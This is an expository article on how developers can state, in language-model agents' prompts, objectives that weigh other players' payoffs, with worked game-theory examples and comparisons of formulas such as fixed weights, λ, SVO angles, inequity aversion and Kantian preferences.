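# Prompting language-model agents to weigh other agents' payoffs

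## Games, payoffs and objectives stated in a prompt

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, chooses the actions. When several agents interact, their developers can instruct each one to pursue its own gain or to give some weight to the others' gains too.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose "cooperate" or "defect" without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. An agent that counts only its own points should defect, because defecting earns it 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Suppose the developer then adds "Your goal is to maximise the total points of both players" to each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives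 before anything else. The payoffs are unchanged, but an agent that follows this instruction will cooperate, because cooperating brings the total to 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 2 against a defector.

### The game and its vocabulary

In game theory, the participants are players, and a player's payoff is the number the game assigns to that player for an outcome. The table gives the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with the row player's first.

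| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defection is the row player's best reply to both cooperation (5 against 3) and defection (1 against 0). An action that is the best reply to everything the others might do is dominant, so defection is dominant for the row player and, by symmetry, for the column player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own action. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which yields a social welfare (the sum of all payoffs) of 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

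This makes the game a social dilemma, in which all do better if all cooperate, yet each can have a private reason not to. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test, which also requires that any one player's switch from defection to cooperation raise the sum of payoffs, whatever the others are doing. The table passes, because the total rises from 2 to 5 when one player cooperates and from 5 to 6 when both do. If the lone defector's payoff rose from 5 to 7, the game would fail the test, because the total would be 7 when one player defects and only 6 when both cooperate. An agent instructed to maximise the total would then have a reason to defect on a cooperator.

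The stag hunt and the public goods game also recur in this literature. In the stag hunt, each player either hunts a stag, which pays well only if the other player hunts too, or forages for a smaller but safe payoff. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) explains that it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage. Players can end up foraging, even though both would get more by hunting, because a lone hunter gets the lowest payoff. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their own money to put into a common fund, which is multiplied and then divided equally among all players. With four players and a fund that doubles, a contributed dollar brings the group two dollars but its giver only fifty cents, so a selfish player keeps the dollar.

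Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, call a dilemma strict when defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and partial when it does so only in some circumstances. The prisoner's dilemma is strict and the stag hunt is partial. The difference matters when writing instructions because mutual trust is enough for selfish players to cooperate in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

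All of this assumes a single meeting. If the same two players meet again and can react to earlier moves, cooperation may benefit even a selfish player. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Over six rounds with the payoffs above, constant defection scores 10 points and constant cooperation scores 18. The highest possible score is 20, from cooperating five times and defecting in the last round. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 play six-round games of this sort, with tit-for-tat players among its partners. Cooperation in such a game is weak evidence that an agent gives any weight to its partner's payoff, and a single round with no later meetings is a cleaner test.

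### Three places where concern for others can enter

A chat model receives its input as one sequence of text with marked parts. One part is the system prompt, which the developer writes and places before the messages from users or other agents. It usually sets out a role, some rules and the form an answer should take. The model generates its reply piece by piece, with each piece based on all the text so far. A sentence about the other player's points therefore influences the reply in the same way as the description of the game does. The sentence doesn't change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, so if the developer deletes it, the next game starts with the same model as before.

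A developer who wants agents to take account of one another could change the payoffs in the environment, the objective stated in the prompt, or the dispositions the model learns in training. People easily confuse these because in a simple game all three can produce the same moves.

Changing the environment's payoffs changes what the players actually receive. Fines and bonuses do this, as does the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues study, in which each player keeps a fixed share of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree to exchange half their earnings, the outcome that paid 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator pays 2.5 to each. Cooperating then earns a player 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. A selfish agent will therefore cooperate under this agreement without any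 instruction to consider the other player's welfare.

The stated objective leaves the payoffs alone. Huang and colleagues ran a simulation in which five agents fish from a shared stock, and they switched between a selfish and a prosocial prompt by rewriting a single line, the one that gives the agent's goal. Both versions explain the goal with the same example, in which the agent catches 10 fish and the others catch 40. The selfish line puts the agent's reward at 10 and the prosocial line puts it at 50. The simulation credits the agent with 10 in either case. (Strictly, then, the prosocial line misdescribes the payoff in order to convey the objective. An agent that took it literally would have a false belief about the game, and it is not obvious from its catch alone whether it has adopted a goal or accepted a false statement about its reward.)

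Prompting and reward exchange differ most when the other player defects. Under the contract, a cooperator who meets a defector in the prisoner's dilemma still collects 2.5 points. An agent that cooperates because it was prompted to maximise the players' total payoff collects 0, and whoever deployed it bears the loss.

When the prompt states no objective, a model's choices reflect its trained dispositions. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave models a series of dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both. In the paper's 2026 revision, Llama-3-70B without further instruction leaned towards the split that favoured itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total. Huang and colleagues estimated from uninstructed play how much weight five models placed on social welfare.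 The estimates were at or near zero for four models and well above zero for GPT-4o. They rightly treat these estimates as summaries of behaviour, since a model can play as if it weighed payoffs without computing any weight. Still, the models differ enough that an uninstructed model cannot be assumed to play selfishly.

A system prompt changes only the stated objective, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will optimise that objective. A conventional game-playing program computes the objective for each action and picks the action with the highest value, but a language model given an objective in words may not do this. It may add the payoffs incorrectly, respond more to the story around the game than to the numbers, or fall back on whatever behaviour its training favours.

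The stated objective can also be unclear, because the model receives the whole prompt and not just the sentence that interests the experimenter. Phelps and Russell gave some of their GPT-3.5 players an altruistic role, such as a selfless philanthropist. They then gave every player, including the philanthropists, game rules which said that "the object is to earn as much money as possible" and that players should decide in keeping with their role. A philanthropist who defected would have followed the instruction to earn money but not the instruction to stay in role.

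### Where the idea came from

Weighted payoffs began as a way to describe people. Participants in experimental games cooperate more than self-interest predicts, and social psychologists explained this with interdependence theory, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. In this theory, a player applies an "outcome transformation" to the "given matrix" of payoffs set by the rules, then acts on the resulting "effective matrix". An altruist, for example, replaces their own payoff with their partner's, and a competitor replaces it with the difference between the two. Social value orientation (SVO) is psychology's measure of how a person weighs others' outcomes against their own. Economists expressed the same idea as a utility function. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*,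 date the formal models to 1994, when John Ledyard explained unselfish choices by supposing that people maximise a function of their own payoff and the total payoff of the others. Later models added a dislike of inequality, or let a player's altruism depend on how altruistic the others were. Capraro and Perc think that payoffs alone cannot fully explain people's choices. Part of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Responders accept a split of 8 to 2 more readily when the proposer's only alternative was 10 to 0 than when it was 5 to 5, though accepting pays the same in both cases. A formula based only on the payoffs of the available choices cannot reproduce this difference.

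Researchers then applied the formulas to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, by writing the weight on others into that reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on a mix of their own and their partner's reward, and found that making even one of two players prosocial raised the chance that both settled on hunting the stag. McKee and colleagues instead penalised each agent for straying from a target ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others. By 2023, when *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* appeared, SVO had a second definition, alongside the psychological one, as an intrinsic motivation that transforms an agent's reward. That year, researchers also began describing such preferences in prompts. Horton and colleagues replaced the training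 reward with one-sentence personas such as "You only care about the total payoff of both players", and Phelps and Russell, whose paper first appeared in 2023, used character descriptions that mention no payoffs. The oldest GPT-3 models did not respond to Horton's sentences, as Phelps and Russell note, but newer ones did. Huang and colleagues have since expressed the prompts in the economists' mathematics, treating the selfish instruction as a weight of zero on social welfare and the group instruction as the limit as that weight grows.

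### What a developer has to settle

Anyone who states an objective in an agent's prompt needs to establish separately which objective to state, whether the agent follows it, and whether following it gives good outcomes, because answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

An instruction to "care about the other player" could mean maximising the total payoff, making the payoffs fair, or maximising the other player's payoff alone, and these objectives can lead to different moves. Horton and colleagues also used a persona that cares only about fairness between the players. If two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each does best by matching the other's move, since the payoffs are equal both when they cooperate (3 each) and when they defect (1 each). Mutual defection is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, and the instruction gives the agents no reason to leave it. Instructing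 them to maximise the total payoff removes that equilibrium.

Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent follows the instruction, because a model's explanation of its choice is not sufficient evidence. Horton and colleagues found that their personas mostly behaved as described, but in one dictator game DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose the more equal split when instructed to care only about fairness. A developer who tested only the other games would have missed this.

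An agent may follow its instruction perfectly and still get poor results. Suppose one player of the prisoner's dilemma maximises the total and the other maximises its own points. The prosocial agent cooperates, the selfish one defects, and they earn 0 and 5 points respectively. Social welfare is higher than under mutual defection, at 5 points against 2, but this is the worst outcome in the table for the person whose agent earned nothing. In a shared fishery the total may suffer too, since Huang and colleagues warn that a single defecting agent can be enough to make the stock collapse.

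## Choosing a formula for the weight on others

The formula for weighing others' payoffs determines which option an agent should pick. Suppose an agent can choose among four pairs of payoffs, with its own first and one other player's second: (10, 2), (6, 6), (5, 11) and (1, 13). A selfish agent picks (10, 2). An agent that maximises the total picks (5, 11), one that wants equal payoffs picks (6, 6), and one that counts only the other player's payoff picks (1, 13).

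### A fixed weight

The simplest formula is the mix (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff. The agent is selfish at w = 0, counts both players equally at w = 0.5, and ignores its own payoff at w = 1. The four splits score 10 − 8w, 6, 5 + 6w and 1 + 12w. The agent chooses 10 and 2 if w is below 5/14 (about 0.36), 5 and 11 if w is between 5/14 and 2/3, and 1 and 13 if w is above 2/3. No value of w makes it choose 6 and 6, because that split beats 10 and 2 only if w is above 1/2, and beats 5 and 11 only if w is below 1/6.

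Economists usually leave the agent's own payoff at full weight and add something to it. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) starts its review of such models with Ledyard's: own payoff + a × the sum of the others' payoffs, where a negative a represents spite. For two players, a = w/(1 − w), the number of points the agent would give up for the other player to gain one.

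Huang and colleagues use own payoff + λ × the sum of all payoffs, a form they take from Apt and Schäfer (2011), *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. The agent's own payoff appears twice here, once alone and once inside the sum, so for two players the formula amounts to (1 + λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff. Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which action maximises it. Dividing by 1 + 2λ makes the two weights add up to 1 and gives the conversion:

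w = λ/(1 + 2λ), or in reverse λ = w/(1 − 2w).

Setting λ = 1 gives w = 1/3, so the agent counts each of its own points as much as two of the other player's. This setting is easy to misread as equal concern. However large λ becomes, w stays below 1/2, so no λ will make an agent choose 1 point for itself and 13 for the other player over 5 and 11, since it would give up 4 points for the other player to gain 2.

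With n players, the sum of the others' payoffs is (n − 1) times their average. The formula becomes (1 + λ) × own payoff + λ(n − 1) × others' average, and dividing by 1 + nλ gives

w = λ(n − 1)/(1 + nλ).

As λ grows, this approaches (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five players. A total weight of 0.8 on others means 0.2 for each of the four others and 0.2 for the agent itself. The λ form cannot go beyond equal weight per player, whatever the size of the group, so a developer who wants an agent to put others ahead of itself needs w or a.

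That ceiling also offers some protection. Huang and colleagues prove that if an outcome maximises the total and is a Nash equilibrium among selfish players, it remains an equilibrium for every λ of zero or more. A player who departs from such an outcome cannot raise its own payoff or the total, so it cannot raise a weighted sum of the two. The guarantee no longer holds when agents weight others' payoffs above their own. Suppose each of two players can give up 4 points so that the other gains 2. Selfish players keep their points, which also maximises the total. Two agents with w = 1 both give up their points, and each ends up 2 points worse off than if both had kept them.

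Apt and Schäfer point out that all the players' transformed payoffs add up to (1 + nλ) times the original total, so the transformation never changes which outcomes are best for the group. Mixing each player's payoff with the average of the others' payoffs also leaves the best outcomes unchanged if every player uses the same w, because the transformed payoffs then add up to the original total.

### Angles and shared earnings

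Psychologists express the weight as an angle. An agent with social value orientation θ maximises cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff, so a weight of w in the mix corresponds to θ = arctan(w/(1 − w)). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use prompts to assign language models four of these orientations: individualistic (0°), prosocial (45°), which maximises the overall benefit, altruistic (90°), and competitive (−45°), which maximises the difference between the two payoffs. The mix cannot express the competitive objective, because its weights must add up to 1, and weights of 1 and −1 add up to zero however they are scaled. Zhang and colleagues want the whole range because they think different roles call for different orientations. They think, for example, that a nurse should put the patient first and that a lawyer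 should consider only the client.

"Angle" can also mean an angle of payoffs, which can be confused with θ, the angle of weights above. Zhang and colleagues calculate the payoff angle from behaviour, as the arctangent of the average amount an agent gives others divided by the average amount it gives itself. The two angles agree if the available options lie on a circle around the zero point. The standard questionnaire centres its options on 50 coins each, so its score subtracts 50 from both amounts before calculating the angle. In most games, the options are not laid out this way. Among the four splits, a selfish agent, whose weight angle is 0°, chooses 10 and 2, which gives a payoff angle of 11°. A total-maximiser, whose weight angle is 45°, chooses 5 and 11, which gives a payoff angle of 66°.

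Designers can build either meaning into an objective. An agent that weighs both players equally picks 5 and 11. A 45° target for the ratio of payoffs, the kind McKee and colleagues used, pulls an agent towards 6 and 6. A developer who specifies "an SVO of 45 degrees" therefore also needs to state which angle it refers to.

Reward exchange gives the same formula. If every player keeps a share s of its earnings and splits the rest equally among the others, as in Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), each receives s × own earnings + (1 − s) × the others' average, which is the mix with w = 1 − s. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of players, everyone receives an equal part of the total, so a selfish player does best by maximising that total.

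The match depends on all players exchanging at the same rate. If only one player gives away 40% of its earnings and gets nothing back, it keeps 0.6 × its earnings, so the actions that maximised its earnings before still do. The recipient gains a reason to help the giver, because it now profits when the giver does well. Instructing one agent to use w = 0.4 instead changes that agent's objective and doesn't change the other player's incentives. Unlike prompting, reward exchange also requires a currency that all players value equally and an agreement they cannot break.

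The weight also depends on the details of the scheme. In a model proposed by Chen and Kempe, as Willis and colleagues interpret it, players put part of their earnings into a common fund, which is split equally among all players. If two players each put in 40% of their earnings, each gets half of their own contribution back. Each therefore keeps 0.8 of their own earnings and receives 0.2 of the other's, so w is 0.2, not 0.4. Willis and colleagues also consider a matrix of shares, in which each player can pass different proportions to different recipients. A prompt could do the same with a separate weight for each named agent, which makes sense if an agent's actions affect only some of the others.

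In their work on multi-step games, Willis and colleagues set the weights by the ratio of the share of its own reward that an agent keeps to the share of any one co-player's reward that it receives. They tested ratios from 20:1 down to 1:1, reasoning that an agent typically chooses between taking a benefit and letting one co-player have it. A ratio of k to 1 corresponds to λ = 1/(k − 1) and, when the others' payoffs are averaged, to w = (n − 1)/(k + n − 1). The table gives some equivalents.

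| Own point : one other player's point | λ | w, two players | Angle of weights, two players | w, five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 11° | 0.44 |
| 2 : 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 27° | 0.67 |
| 3 : 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 34° | 0.73 |
| 1 : 1 | only in the limit | 0.50 | 45° | 0.80 |
| 1 : 2 | none | 0.67 | 63° | 0.89 |

The ratio is probably the safest of these numbers to write down alongside any formula, because it keeps its meaning when the group grows.

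### What "others' payoff" refers to

With more than two players, "others' payoff" can mean a sum or an average. Suppose one of five agents fishing from a shared stock can catch 10 more fish, or leave them and let each of the four others catch 5 more. If a weight of w = 0.4 applies to the others' average, taking the fish is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and leaving them is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the agent takes them. If the same weight applies to the sum, leaving them is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the agent leaves them. In a group of five, a weight of 0.4 on the sum has the same effect as a weight of about 0.73 on the average.

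The literature has no single convention. Ledyard's formula sums the others' payoffs, reward exchange averages them, and the λ form sums everyone's, including the agent's own. With an average, the weight on each other agent falls as the group grows. At w = 0.4, the agent values another player's point at two-thirds of its own in a pair, but at only one-sixth in a group of five. With a sum, that rate stays fixed, but the agent's own payoff makes up a smaller share of the total weight as the group grows. At w = 0.4 with a hundred others, that share is about 1.5%. A sum suits a developer who cares about the rate at which an agent trades its own gain against another individual's, and an average suits one who wants to guarantee the agent's own payoff a fixed share of the objective.

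A different ambiguity arises even between two players. An agent could give weight to the other's raw payoff, meaning the points the game awards, or to how well the other is doing by its own objective, which may already include concern for the first agent. Call the two objectives U₁ and U₂ and the raw payoffs x₁ and x₂. If both agents put a weight of 0.4 on each other's objective, then

U₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.4U₂ and U₂ = 0.6x₂ + 0.4U₁.

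Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.24x₂ + 0.16U₁. Solving for U₁ gives U₁ ≈ 0.71x₁ + 0.29x₂. The effective weight on the other agent's raw payoff is about 0.29 rather than 0.4 because the other agent's objective includes concern for the first agent's payoff. In general, a shared weight of w on objectives acts like a weight of w/(1 + w) on raw payoffs, which approaches 1/2 as w approaches 1. When w = 1, the equations reduce to U₁ = U₂ and no longer contain payoffs, so two agents that want only what the other wants have no basis for choosing.

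The effective weight also depends on the partner. If the other agent is selfish, its objective is its raw payoff and the weight stays at 0.4. If the other agent uses 0.8, the first agent's effective weight drops to 0.12, because the partner's objective depends mostly on the first agent's own success. An agent can hardly calculate its effective weight without knowing its partner's instructions. Using raw payoffs avoids this problem, and all the conversions above assume them.

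Some economists have deliberately made the weight depend on the partner. In David Levine's model, as Capraro and colleagues set it out, an agent's weight on another player is (own altruism + k × the other's altruism)/(1 + k), where k runs from 0 to 1. An agent with altruism 0.6 and k = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.6 to a partner like itself and 0.4 to a selfish one. Levine introduced this formula because Ledyard's fixed weights did not match behavior in the ultimatum game. He estimated how spiteful people are from how often they reject offers, and found that proposers facing such people should offer much more than they do. Levine's model fits the data quite well, but an agent can apply it only if it knows or can guess how altruistic the others are.

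### When the distribution matters

Maximising total payoff takes no account of who gets what. An agent that does so prefers 0 and 17 to 8 and 8, and if it has ten dollars to divide between itself and someone else, it has no preference, since every division adds up to ten. (With any finite λ it keeps all ten, because its own payoff breaks the tie.) Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a sum can produce unfair outcomes. Their experiments could not have revealed this, because they used only settings in which the highest total was also the fair result and the best one for each agent. The success of their prosocial prompt is therefore no evidence that a total is a safe objective in settings where the highest total is unfair or is not the best result for every agent.

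Changing w doesn't help, as the four splits showed. To choose 6 and 6 the agent needs a weight that varies with who is ahead, and the inequity aversion model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt provides one:

own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

A player who trails you by 3 points adds 3 to the second total before averaging, and one who leads you adds nothing. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. With two players, an agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff, which is the ordinary mix with w = β. An agent that is behind maximises (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff, so its weight on the other player is negative. An agent with these preferences picks 6 and 6 from the four splits if β exceeds 0.5.

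The negative weight is a serious drawback for a developer who wants helpful agents. With α above 1/6, an inequity-averse agent prefers 4 points each to 5 for itself and 11 for the other player, so it would give up one point to reduce the other player's payoff by seven.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's formula allows the weight on the other player to be positive or negative. For two players it is again the mix, with w = ρ when the agent is ahead and w = σ when it is behind. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α reproduces Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and setting both to 0.5 ranks outcomes by total payoff. An agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 chooses 6 and 6 from the four splits, but it prefers 5 and 11 to 4 and 4. It gives more weight to whoever has less, and it never prefers a lower payoff for the other player when its own payoff is unchanged. For a pair of agents this seems the most useful of the distribution-sensitive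 formulas, though it requires choosing a second number.

A worst-off rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, needs no numerical weight, since the agent maximises the lowest payoff anyone receives. It also picks 6 and 6, and prefers 5 and 11 to 4 and 4. But it gives no weight to anyone above the minimum, so an agent following it would choose 6 and 6 over 5 and 1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates with a cooperator, because the lowest payoff is then 3 rather than 0, and defects against a defector, because the lowest payoff is then 1 rather than 0. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues note that the game no longer counts as a social dilemma if welfare is measured by the lowest payoff, because cooperating can then make the group worse off.

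James Andreoni and John Miller used a formula that covers the ground between the total and the worst-off rule. For two players it is

(a × own payoffᵖ + (1 − a) × other's payoffᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mix, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lower of the two payoffs. With equal weights, an agent facing the four splits still picks 5 and 11 at p = −1 but switches to 6 and 6 by p = −5. The formula works only with positive payoffs, and few developers will have a clear idea of which p they want, so it suits describing behaviour better than instructing an agent.

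All of these distribution-sensitive rules need a baseline for comparing the players, which a fixed weight does not. Adding 5 points to the other player's payoff in every outcome does not change the choices of an agent with a fixed w, because all its options gain the same amount. But the same change can move an inequity-averse agent from ahead to behind, which reverses the sign of the weight it puts on the other player's payoff. The developer has to decide whether the comparison covers one round, the whole game, or everything the players own.

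Experiments with people suggest which formulas describe human choices. Capraro and colleagues report that, of the dictators Andreoni and Miller studied, 23% behaved as perfectly selfish, 14% split equally and 6% acted as if they maximised the total, while the other 57% fell somewhere in between. When Charness and Rabin compared classes of preferences on their own dictator games, narrow self-interest accounted for 68% of the choices, inequity aversion for 75%, and positive weights on the other player, whether one is ahead or behind, for 97%. Because that last class allows any positive pair with σ no larger than ρ, its result is better evidence for positive weights in general than for particular values. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel got their best fit from a combination of selfishness, concern for the total and concern for the worst-off. Wording also affects choices, as people are more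 likely to choose the equal option when it is called "more fair" and the option with the larger total when it is called "more generous".

These results are useful to someone who wants agents to stand in for people in a simulation. They are much weaker guidance for someone designing an agent to serve its users, who has to decide which outcomes are desirable. People also disagree about whether equal shares are fair. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues had people produce something and then divide the proceeds. Output depended partly on effort and partly on luck-like differences in talent. The researchers classed 40% of participants as wanting equal shares regardless of effort or talent, 43% as wanting to reward effort but not talent, and 17% as wanting each share to match what the person had produced. When agents contribute unequally, a developer who uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula adopts the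 first of those views, perhaps without meaning to.

### Acting as if the other player did the same

One further formula gets cooperation without mentioning the other's payoff. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull named it *homo moralis*, and Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, describe it as self-interest balanced with a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted alike. (They train a model on it, where the other formulas here have served mainly as rewards or prompts.) In a game where both players have the same options, the agent maximises

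(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if the other player took the same action.

The degree of morality κ runs from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with κ = 1 compares the 3 points it would get if everyone cooperated with the 1 point it would get if everyone defected, so it cooperates.

In a simple case, κ is equivalent to an ordinary weight on the other player's payoff. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two players gets to choose among the four splits. An agent with κ = 1 chooses the split that would be best for it if both players made the same choice. Since it is equally likely to be on either side, it maximises half the total payoff. For a general κ, the agent maximises own payoff + κ × other's payoff, which is Ledyard's formula with a = κ, or w = κ/(1 + κ). Like λ, κ cannot give the other's payoff more weight than the agent's own.

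In other games, following the Kantian rule and maximising the total lead to different choices. In a stag hunt, for example, suppose hunting together pays 4 each, foraging pays 3 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone pays nothing. If the other player is certain to forage, an agent maximising the total also forages, for a total of 6 rather than 3. An agent with κ = 1 hunts, because it considers only what each action would pay if both players took it, and hunting would pay 4 rather than 3. Hunting anyway is attractive if the agent's example might persuade others to hunt, but in a single meeting with a known forager the agent loses 3 points and nobody benefits.

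## Working out how much weight a game requires

To find the weight at which an agent should change its move, you first replace each payoff in the table with the value the formula gives it. You then find the agent's best reply to each thing the others might do, and solve for the weight at which that reply changes.

For the mix (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff there is a shortcut. Suppose that cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent g points and brings the other player b points. Cooperating then changes the mix by wb − (1 − w)g, which is positive when

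w > g/(g + b).

In the λ form, an agent that cooperates gives up g points and raises the total by b − g, so cooperating is better when λ > g/(b − g). If b is smaller than g, the total falls and no λ is large enough. Both g and b can depend on what the other player does, so a game may have more than one threshold.

Huang and colleagues suggest that designers compute the minimum weight for each kind of interaction, although their own prosocial prompt just tells the agent to maximise the total payoff. Maximising the total meets every finite λ threshold, but it also requires the agent to give up almost a point whenever someone else would gain one, which may be more than its user wants.

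### The prisoner's dilemma

Here is the prisoner's dilemma with the mix applied to both players, the row player's value first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 5w, 5 − 5w |
| Row player defects | 5 − 5w, 5w | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5w, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 0.4 (λ above 2). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 0.2 (λ above 1/3). The threshold is lower against a defector because cooperating then lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 4, compared with 2 and 3 against a cooperator.

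Defection stays dominant when w is below 0.2, and cooperation is dominant above 0.4. Between the two, the agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Game theorists call a game with these best replies chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to keep going only if the other swerves. At w = 0.3, a lone defector gets 3.5, mutual cooperation gives 3 each, a lone cooperator gets 1.5 and mutual defection gives 1 each. In two of the equilibria one agent defects and the other cooperates, but the agents have the same instruction, and it doesn't specify which of them should defect. In a third equilibrium each agent cooperates with probability 5w − 1, which is half the time at w = 0.3. The total then averages 4.5 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Agents that cooperate about half the time could therefore be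 following the prompt exactly, though a developer might conclude that they were ignoring it.

Different payoffs can reverse the order of the thresholds. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3 and mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the agent would need a weight of 0.2 to cooperate with a cooperator and 0.4 to cooperate with a defector. Between those weights, its best reply is to match the other player's move, so the transformed game is a stag hunt. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, defecting always earns the defector 1 point and cooperating always gives the other player 3. Because these amounts don't depend on the other player's move, the only threshold is 0.25.

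Under inequity aversion, by contrast, the weight depends on who is ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, defecting on a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead and is worth 5 − 5β, so an agent with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate. Cooperating with a defector leaves it 5 points behind and is worth −5α, which is always less than the 1 point it gets by defecting. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one however strongly the agents dislike inequality. In Charness and Rabin's formula, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium if ρ, the weight when ahead, exceeds 0.4 and σ, the weight when behind, exceeds 0.2. It would remain stable with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the values that favored the equal split in the earlier example with four splits.

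### A public goods game

In the earlier four-player game with a doubling fund, each contributed dollar costs its giver 50 cents and brings each of the other three players 50 cents. These amounts are the same whatever the others contribute, so there is no range in which the game turns into chicken.

If w applies to the others' average payoff, then g and b are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. If it applies to the sum of their payoffs, b rises to 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.25. An agent with a stated weight of 0.3 should therefore keep all its money on the first reading and contribute all of it on the second. The λ threshold is 0.5 either way, since a contributed dollar costs the agent 50 cents and raises the total by a dollar.

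With n players and a multiplier of k, the threshold for the averaged form is 1 − k/n. Willis and colleagues also consider a fund that multiplies the first part of each player's contribution by more than the rest. If four players each have a dollar, and the fund triples the first 50 cents from each and doubles the rest, an agent should give nothing if its weight w is below 0.25, half its money if w is between 0.25 and 0.5, and all of it if w is above 0.5.

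Whether larger groups need more weight depends on the game. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer show that the required λ rises with the number of players in a public goods game, but falls in a prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator benefits every other player by a fixed amount. Willis and colleagues' multiplayer version of the dilemma instead divides a fixed benefit among the other players. The table gives the thresholds for all three games, with each cooperator giving up 1 point in both dilemmas.

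| What cooperating does | w on the average, 4 players | w on the average, 10 players | Own point : one other's, 4 players | Own point : one other's, 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 2 points to each other player | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 : 1 | 18 : 1 |
| Gives the others 3 points to share | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| Adds to a fund that doubles | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3 : 1 | 2.25 : 1 |

When the others share 3 points, the required w rises from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the agent cares about each individual as much as before. In a doubling fund with a hundred players, the threshold is 0.98. An agent at that threshold still values a dollar for itself slightly more than two dollars for any other player, so a high w doesn't necessarily mean near-total self-denial.

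### When agents agree on the goal but not on the move

Suppose that in a stag hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag is the best reply to a stag hunter at any weight. Against a hare hunter, hunting stag is worth 3w and hunting hare is worth 2, so the agent needs a weight above 2/3 to switch to stag. At equal weight (w = 0.5), both hunting hare is therefore still an equilibrium. An agent that switches to stag alone loses 2 points while the other player gains only 1, so the total falls from 4 to 3, and no λ can make the switch attractive.

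A weight above 2/3 removes the bad equilibrium in this game, since each agent then hunts stag even if it expects the other not to. But an agent with that weight values a point for another agent more than twice as much as a point for itself, so it will make wasteful sacrifices in other games.

Equal weight does reduce how much the agent needs to trust the other player. A selfish agent should hunt stag if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 2/3. For an agent with weight w, the threshold is 2/3 − w, or about 17% at equal weight. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's results with learning agents.

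The weight required depends a good deal on the payoffs for hunting hare. Willis and colleagues use a stag hunt in which hunting hare together gives each agent 1 instead of 2, with everything else the same. If one agent alone switches to stag, the total payoff now rises from 2 to 3, and any weight above 1/3 makes hunting stag dominant. To judge whether a stated weight will be enough, a developer should therefore check whether the first agent to cooperate raises or lowers the total.

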